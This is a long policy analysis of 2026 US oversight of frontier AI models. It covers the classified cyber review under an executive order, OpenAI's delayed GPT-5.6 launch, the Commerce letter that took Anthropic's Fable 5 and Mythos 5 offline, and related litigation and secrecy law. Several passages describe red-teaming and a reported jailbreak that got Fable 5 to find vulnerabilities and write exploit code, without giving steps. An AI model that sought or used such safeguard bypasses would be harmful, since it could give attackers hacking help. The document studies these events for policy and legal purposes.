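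OpenAI complied on June 26. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited the preview at the government's request. OpenAI also wrote there that it did not want this sort of government involvement to be the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

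Accounts differ on how much say the government had over individual customers' access. OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent a list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. Techopedia cites The Information's account of an internal memo about approving access "customer by customer", but that wording doesn't specify who approved it.

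Notice, feedback and approval are legally distinct, but the distinction probably made little difference to OpenAI that week. It wanted a broad release as soon as possible and needed the government's goodwill to get one, so it probably would not have insisted on a customer that an official had objected to. It is not known whether officials objected to anyone, and OpenAI did not publish the list of customers.

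GPT-5.6 fell short of the highest danger level in OpenAI's own public standard. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs in the software behind Chrome and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. On one hacking benchmark, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip to search for ways around the model's safeguards. The government may still have been right to be cautious, because OpenAI conceded that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model. But these results mean that officials were applying a different standard from the company's. They have not said what it was, or whether the NSA's director ever designated GPT-5.6 a covered model.

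CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington who stayed to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

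The official was right that the order requires no permission. But OpenAI, which had planned an open launch, waited 13 days and went ahead only after more tests and meetings, presumably because of what had happened to Anthropic's models two weeks before.

The improvised process also departed from the order's sequence. Under section 3, the government examines a model before the partners get it, but the partners were using GPT-5.6 while CAISI was still testing it. CAISI was the only tester Axios named, yet section 3 gives it no direct role and only has the agencies consult its parent, NIST. The framework may have resolved these discrepancies.

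A short, limited release can be useful. OpenAI wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards blocked legitimate security work, which is hard to find out without real users, and its outside experts kept attacking the model in the meantime. A 13-day delay is reasonable for those benefits. But a customer left off the list had no published rule to consult and no way to know whether the wait would last two weeks or six months.

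### What Gold Eagle does

Some reports have linked the choice of partners to a programme called Gold Eagle. Officially, Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in section 2(d). The White House launched it on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) states that it was already handling reports of flaws. The announcement does not mention approving who may use a model.

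Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the government would now have to approve who joins Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, which gives early access to Mythos, and OpenAI had done the same for a similar programme called Daybreak. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, and one source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of the approvals. Quartz (2026), working from the same report, described this as a plan that was still taking shape. The White House replied, according to The Next Web, that companies take part voluntarily and that officials do not approve releases.

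The public documents support the narrower description. Section 2(d) covers scanning, checking and patching, while section 3 covers the selection of trusted partners. The Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA work on both, so CNBC's source may have been describing partner selection but calling it Gold Eagle, the programme that had just launched. It's also possible that officials gave Gold Eagle a role in selecting partners without announcing it.

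Even in its official role, Gold Eagle could affect who gets a model. An organisation needs a strong model to do much of the scanning, so a place in the programme would be a good argument for early access. Officials who assign the work would therefore have some influence over the partner lists without formally approving anyone. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted that it was unclear at the launch how private companies would join.

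### One agency, two jobs

The NSA helps write the cyber test, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. Trump also had the Treasury and CISA help design the test, which is some protection against an odd threshold. But they have no vote on the result. The director only has to consult other officials and can overrule all of them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan Liu, objects that nobody outside this small group can catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer loses weeks and the government wastes its testers' time. The developer might suspect an error but can't check the test. If the NSA wrongly passes a dangerous model, the model goes on sale without the extra precautions, and probably nobody would complain until someone used it in an attack.

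The NSA may also benefit from designating a model as covered. The government may see covered models before other organisations do, and an agency that works on cyber operations might well want that early access. If so, it has a reason to set the threshold for designation low. Developers would presumably push for a higher threshold, and they may have considerable influence because the arrangement depends on their willingness to take part.

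There is still a case for giving the job to the NSA, because it employs many of the people who best understand offensive hacking and because the test questions need to stay secret. If they became public, developers could train their models on the answers, and the test would soon be useless. Neither reason explains why the same office should also have the final say on grading. Tech Policy Press raises a related worry that developers' staff without security clearances may never learn the criteria used to judge their own model.

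### Who counts as a trusted partner

The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it lists no qualifications for receiving that access. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners' names or even which companies officials had invited to take part.

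Criteria for early access would be hard to write, because the organisations that need a model most are often the worst at guarding it. In section 2(c) of the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital has a lot of old software to repair and perhaps one person to look after it, while a large bank has a security department and can promise to log every use of the model. If "trusted" mainly means "unlikely to leak", the bank will get access before the hospital, even though the order was supposed to help places like the hospital.

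Early access is also worth money. Suppose two security firms are competing for a contract with an airline. One has had a new model for five weeks and can show the airline a list of flaws in its booking system, while the other has never used the model. The first firm will probably win, and it might deserve to, but its rival will reasonably want to know how it was chosen for early access.

The developer has its own reasons to favour certain organisations, such as its largest customers or companies it hopes to win over, and the government could have worse reasons. The Center for American Progress, which is openly hostile to the administration, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything similar has happened, but no published rule would forbid it and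 the choice could stay secret. A rejected organisation also has no announced way to appeal, and might not know it had been considered.

CISA has faced a milder form of this problem. In 2021 it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which agencies and companies plan defences together, but it did not publish clear membership requirements. Liu notes that the first members were mostly very large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud. CISA's own advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join.

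### The smaller developers' complaint

Small AI companies worry about who was included in the August briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of those conversations. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to Trump asking for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, thanked the administration for its efforts but objected to the confidential process. According to Stan, the coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs and leaves everyone else uninformed.

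A start-up that expects to have a very capable model next year needs to know whether to budget for a month's delay and whether its engineers will lose access to the model during the review. OpenAI's lawyers can look this up, but the start-up has to guess or volunteer for the process without having read its terms.

Officials have not explained at length why they want to keep the group small, so their reasons have to be inferred. One is that the framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models, so many companies have nothing to submit. The other is security, since each additional user of an unreleased model increases the risk that a spy or careless employee will leak it. Officials also wanted to see adequate safeguards on GPT-5.6 before it became more widely available.

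Security is a good reason to limit who uses a model, but a much weaker reason to limit who reads the rules. Telling a start-up what "state-of-the-art" means, or how long its staff would have to stop work, would not help anyone steal a model. Officials could have briefed fifty companies on the procedure while keeping the test questions secret.

It is less clear how much harm the exclusion does. Nolan notes that companies outside the framework may face fewer obstacles, so a small developer could launch a model while a larger rival waited for its review. But some fear that customers will come to prefer models that seem "government-approved", and companies working with open weights weren't sure they could submit a model at all. The small developers are right to worry if corporate buyers, such as a hospital's purchasing department, start asking whether a model has been through the review.

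### A proposal for outside assessors

Liu's memo proposes splitting the NSA's two jobs and publishing the qualifications for partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the details and costs.

Liu would have federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These are laboratories usually run by universities or nonprofit organisations. Liu suggests four that already do classified cyber or AI work: centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Government agencies would still write the classified test. A developer would give its model directly to one of the centres, whose staff would run the test in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not,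 or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but would use the centre's test results.

The government already does something similar when it buys cloud computing. Under a programme called FedRAMP, independent assessors examine a cloud service's security and write a report, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk.

NIST would publish criteria for selecting partners after public comment. An applicant might have to show that it does important work in a critical sector, has a specific use for the model, can keep the model secure, and will log its use of the model. The public benefit of its access should also match the commercial advantage it gains. Being a customer of the developer would neither qualify nor disqualify an applicant. Officials would review each partner periodically.

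| | First cost | Cost per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | $30–75 million in the first year | $20–50 million |
| Partner criteria | $2.5 million, once | Under $1 million |

Liu expects the centres to carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, using 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work. Combining the extremes of those ranges gives a running cost of between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. These figures are rough, and Liu says the Defense Department would have to make a proper estimate, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle. The main obstacle might be time, because an extra organisation between the developer and the NSA means more coordination within a window of at most 30 days.

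CAISI already tests these models, but Liu argues that it shouldn't do this because its budget is too small for the number and speed of evaluations required, and because the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The small budget is as much a reason to give CAISI more money as to choose another assessor. The second objection is stronger, because any assessor has to be able to work with the classified test.

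The centres' independence is a more serious difficulty. They don't take money from the developers they would assess, so a company could not buy a favourable result, but agencies with a role in the order sponsor all four. A laboratory that depends on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to embarrass the NSA, which is part of that department. The centres' reports would also be classified. If the director overruled a clear finding, the assessors and a few officials would know, but the developer might not. The proposal would therefore do more to catch honest technical mistakes than to restrain an agency determined to get the result it wants.

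The public criteria seem like the better option. Publishing them would take little effort and would not require anyone to reveal a test question, and a hospital or small security firm could read them to see what it lacked. But the criteria would help only if officials chose partners through the framework. Before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company complied.

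## How voluntary cooperation is backed by government power

In June 2026, White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A Commerce Department letter had just led Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market, and three months earlier the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Neither department needed Executive Order 14409 to take these actions, so the order's promise that the review is voluntary did not restrain them.

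### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

Before the launch, Anthropic's teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

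At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic understood the order to cover its foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

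Lutnick did not explain in the letter why these models needed restricting. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and the company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic thought this was a minor lapse. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. If so, the order took Fable away from its users without making the ability any harder to get. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and most of the technical detail comes from its account. As far as is known, Commerce has not published an analysis to compare it with.

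Officials could have made a better case. A gap that appears within days of a launch is a reason to suspect others, and Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable's safeguards better at hacking than nearly any human expert. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, officials may have feared that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the weakness, though this rests on anonymous sources.

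Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control agency, gave the fullest official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Those positions could both be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw, but it would help to know what CAISI told Lutnick before he sent the letter.

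The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of these organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and users began to regain access to Fable on July 1. He announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

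By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more innocent requests from programmers. The Next Web reports that, in exchange for the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for security problems and fix them, to tell officials about malicious activity and to help write standards for later models. The company's own list is more specific:

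- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
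- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this was already happening, and in May it would have looked like ordinary cooperation. But in June, Anthropic was negotiating while the government kept the company's best product off the market. Neither side has said what would happen if Anthropic broke one of these commitments, though Commerce could presumably respond with another letter.

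### How a private letter creates a licence requirement

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of Lutnick's authority. This is the main law on exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The process seems to have worked roughly like this:

1. Commerce normally publishes its restrictions, so an exporter can look up a product and a destination to see whether it needs a licence. Fable and Mythos had not been under any such restriction.
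2. Commerce can also notify one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call the notice an "is-informed" letter, because the duty begins once Commerce has informed the company.
3. Officials have to connect the exports to a danger that the law recognises. Just Security, writing before the letter's wording came out, pointed to weapons of mass destruction. According to Bloomberg's report, Lutnick instead cited the rules on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.
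4. The company must then apply for a licence or stop the exports. Under the Act, a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

Commerce had already sent letters like these to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Such letters usually concern particular buyers or countries, but Anthropic's covered all foreign nationals.

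Imposing such a restriction is also easier than getting an exception from it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler testified that Commerce doesn't need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter, and that no interagency review took place in Anthropic's case.

Congress defined "export" to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person even inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rationale is that an engineer who studies a secret jet-engine design in Ohio can take the knowledge home without shipping anything. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons, so the rule is somewhat narrower than Anthropic's phrase "foreign national" suggests, though it is hard for a website's operator to identify which users belong to these groups.

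The rules on deemed exports fit a chatbot poorly. A Canadian student in Boston who uses Fable receives answers, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce's deemed export regulations leave out compiled software, and since 2009 the department has advised companies that providing computing power over the internet is generally not an export in itself. Officials could reply that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, or that an employee who works on the weights plainly has access to such technology. The second reply is a good argument for restricting some of Anthropic's researchers but does little to justify cutting off its customers. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended before any court ruled on the question.

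A company that wants to challenge a federal agency usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to follow set procedures and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. Companies mostly can't do this with export controls, because section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts export-control functions from the rule-making requirements and the ordinary provisions for judicial review.

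One of the two challenges still open to a company is to argue that officials went entirely beyond what the Act permits, but the company would have to show a very clear violation. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, tried this after the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing.

A company can also argue that the order violates the Constitution. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting access to a model through its developer's service would be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens. Courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. In 1999 a federal appeals panel reached a similar conclusion about licences for exporting encryption code, though the court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. The case was about code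 written by a person, and judges might well see a chatbot's output differently.

Anthropic therefore had an argument to make in court, and a judge can act within weeks in an emergency. But the controls lasted only 18 days. A company that is losing sales every day and expects to need the department's goodwill for its next model will usually do better by negotiating.

### What the government can demand as a customer

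Export controls work by restricting who can get a model. The security agencies also have power over developers because they buy models. In NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, President Trump told the agencies how to use that power.

Section 2(c) of the White House text requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that companies cannot significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They can use "contractual clauses or other means" to do this.

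The word "capability" makes the rule demanding. A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time, and it would still be able to do so after signing a contract that forbids it. To remove that capability, an agency would need a copy of the model on its own systems that the developer could not reach.

One reason for the rule is that a unit in the middle of an operation shouldn't lose its software over a contract dispute. But the rule makes it harder for a developer to fix a dangerous fault quickly. It also removes one of the few outside limits on how an agency uses a model, because the developer could no longer suspend the service if it discovered a use the contract forbade.

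Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts "for default or for convenience" with vendors that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law allows. If an agency ends a contract for convenience, it pays for the work already done. If it ends the contract for default, meaning the vendor failed to perform, the vendor may have to cover the cost of a replacement and will find it harder to win the next contract. The rule also applies to subcontractors, including developers that supply the Pentagon through a larger defence company. An agency head who grants a waiver must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

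CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely consider the termination rule a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The rule covers more than that dispute, because the policies in section 2 also forbid building ideological bias into AI. Trump did not define bias there or say how many incidents make a pattern. A company that sells nothing to the security agencies can ignore the rule, but one that depends on them has a reason to cooperate well before anyone threatens its contract.

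### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department had already gone beyond ending a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept similar language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

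On February 27 Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, but some accounts date the designation to February because of his earlier announcement. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

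Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, compares the results.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
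| Decision | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic on all but one claim | September 25, 2026: for the department, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The designation was unconstitutional retaliation | Claude's restrictions were a risk that the Act covers |
| Latest known position | Ruling in effect as of September 25 | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. She saw no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The judges in Washington deferred more to the department on national security and rejected the company's free-speech claim.

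The judges also disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The 2018 law covers the danger that someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority held that manipulating something can simply mean controlling it, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by openly enforcing terms that the department considers too restrictive.

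Henderson's reading makes more sense of the law as a whole. A hidden back door is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it, but the Pentagon could read Anthropic's restrictions in the contract and buy from someone else. The wording does give the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants limits on how the military uses its model will have to consider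 that asking could get it excluded.

This history led some people to suspect that the June directive was also a punishment. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether they are right. Commerce, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, and two weeks later the administration also asked for restraint from OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the government. But Commerce singled out Anthropic for a compulsory order, and if weaker models really could do the same things, officials have yet to explain that choice.

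### Is the voluntary review really a licence?

Several critics argue that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. They come from quite different places politically. Dean Ball served briefly in the Trump administration, Adam Conner works at the progressive Center for American Progress, and Adam Thierer is at the free-market R Street Institute. Their argument is roughly this:

1. If a developer can't safely release a product without officials' approval, it needs a licence in practice, whatever the officials call it.
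2. Officials are able to stop the release of a frontier model or reverse it, as they showed on June 12.
3. They have let developers know that they may use this power on companies that stay out of the voluntary review.
4. Developers have changed their plans as a result, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.
5. So the developer of a leading model needs official approval in practice.

The critics emphasise different problems. Ball had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. Conner concedes in his Center for American Progress article that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the combination of steps and to the secrecy. Thierer, writing with Neil Chilson of the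 Abundance Institute, worries most about uncertainty. They compare the threat to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab and expect companies to delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

Trump expressly denied creating a licence requirement. This was accurate about his executive order, but it did not apply to Lutnick's letter, which demanded "an individually-validated license". Before the directive, the denial looked convincing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had little appetite for regulating the industry. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence requirement without a statute to support it, and the order did not invoke one. However, the Export Control Reform Act is such a statute.

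A better objection is that there are few cases. The critics rely mainly on two, both from June, before officials had finished the August framework. It's also not clear that the government always has more leverage than developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attribute the cancelled signing in May to a few last-minute calls, even though, by their account, that version of the order also disclaimed any mandatory authority. And OpenAI might have agreed to a short preview for its own reasons, so the fourth premise is partly a guess about motives.

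The third premise is stronger because Kessler more or less confirmed it. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. This is hard to reconcile with a review that companies are free to decline.

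But Anthropic had largely followed that pathway, as far as it existed in June. HSF Kramer notes that the company gave the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Anthropic still received the letter. This suggests that "licensing" is slightly too generous a term, because a licensed driver has proof of permission to drive and can find out which offences would take it away. After months of cooperation, Anthropic had no proof that it could keep its models on sale.

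The government's power is more accurately described as a veto than a licence. A developer can launch without waiting for officials to approve, as a licence would require, but they can say no at any time afterwards, for reasons they don't have to give in advance. The critics are right that the review isn't really voluntary for companies with the most capable closed models. It is much less certain that developers now routinely wait for approval, because the evidence comes from only two cases.

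A defender of the directive could accept all this and still argue that security threats are too urgent for public consultation. If the Amazon report had exposed the full abilities of Mythos to anyone with an account, a month of hearings would have been far too slow. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law.

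The need for speed can justify acting before explaining, but not leaving the explanation out. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must state the reasons. The order also expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to an extension, whereas Lutnick's letter had no expiry date.

The need for speed also doesn't explain why the government chose this tool. An American criminal who knew the trick would have been just as dangerous as a foreign one, but the letter still allowed Anthropic to serve the American. It protected against American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

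### When the rule is a letter to one company

A company that disobeys a letter like Lutnick's faces severe penalties, but other developers can't read the rule, and the courts can do little to check it. A competitor that wants to avoid the same treatment doesn't know whether officials were reacting to the jailbreak, the model or the company that made the model.

To fill part of this gap, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A shared scale would be useful, but the companies are writing a standard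 that would be used to judge them, and officials have not promised to follow it.

The letter gives companies some bad incentives. Anthropic had warned loudly about what Mythos could do, and some people thought it had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less about their models' dangers, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

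People who find weaknesses face a similar problem. If a report to the government can take a product off the market for weeks, the developer's rivals have a reason to exaggerate the weaknesses they find, and its friendly partners have a reason not to report them.

Companies may also start checking who their users are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls. Such checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. But millions of people might have to show identity documents to use a chatbot, and the checks would not stop American hackers.

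Members of both parties raised the lack of rules with Kessler. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The letter was already regulation that only one company had to obey, though Kessler may be right in general.

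Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, because a later president can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them. A decent statute could let a Commerce order take effect immediately, as Lutnick's did on June 12, and then require the department to give the company written reasons within a few days. The order could lapse after two weeks unless a judge who had seen the classified evidence extended it.

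It would also make such orders harder to hide. The public learned about the June letter because Anthropic had to explain why a product with hundreds of millions of users had disappeared overnight. If a company received a similar letter about an unannounced model, it would have much less reason to tell anyone.

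## Which information stays secret and on what legal grounds

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency should black out that part and release the rest. A requester who is refused can sue, and the judge can read the disputed pages in private.

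This gives outsiders a way to learn about the government's AI tests even when neither officials nor developers want to talk. But FOIA covers agencies, not companies, so a developer can keep its own copy of a test report private. It also doesn't cover the president's closest staff. According to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal*, that office takes requests for its own records but not for those of the White House Office, which is a separate body. Agencies also only have to release records that exist, so a request won't turn up a rule that officials explained aloud and nobody wrote down.

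Most of what developers and agencies exchange has at least one of these protections:

| Protection | What it covers | FOIA exemption | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government information whose release could damage national security | 1 | The official who classified it, that official's superiors or the president |
| Business confidentiality | Trade secrets and private commercial information from a company | 4 | Mainly the company |
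| Nondisclosure agreement | Whatever the parties agreed to keep private | None of its own | The parties |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Threat information that companies give the government | 3 | The company, for its own copy; agencies have no choice |

### Classification

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 set out the modern rules for classification in 2009. To classify information, an authorised official must decide that releasing it could be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. Officials may not classify something to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Judges can check whether officials followed these rules, but are reluctant to overrule an intelligence agency about what would help a foreign spy.

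The government can only classify information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer's discovery that its own model can write malware therefore isn't classified, though the NSA's result from testing the same ability may be. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it.

Under Executive Order 14409, officials share the classified cyber threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Senator Budd's office says the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with them.

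A 1959 statute also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, whether or not it is classified, and exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure records that another statute keeps secret. A request to the NSA for a list of the models its director has designated would therefore probably fail even if the list were unclassified.

### Business secrets and nondisclosure agreements

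Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a company. In most cases, courts used to ask whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Then the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops earned from food stamps, and a grocery trade group took the case to the Supreme Court.

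In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the harm test. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government has promised to keep it private. The court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

This helps AI developers a lot. A company that gives CAISI details of how it trained an unreleased model now has to show that it keeps such details private, as developers generally do, rather than that a rival could profit from them. Individual officials also have a reason to be careful, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorisation.

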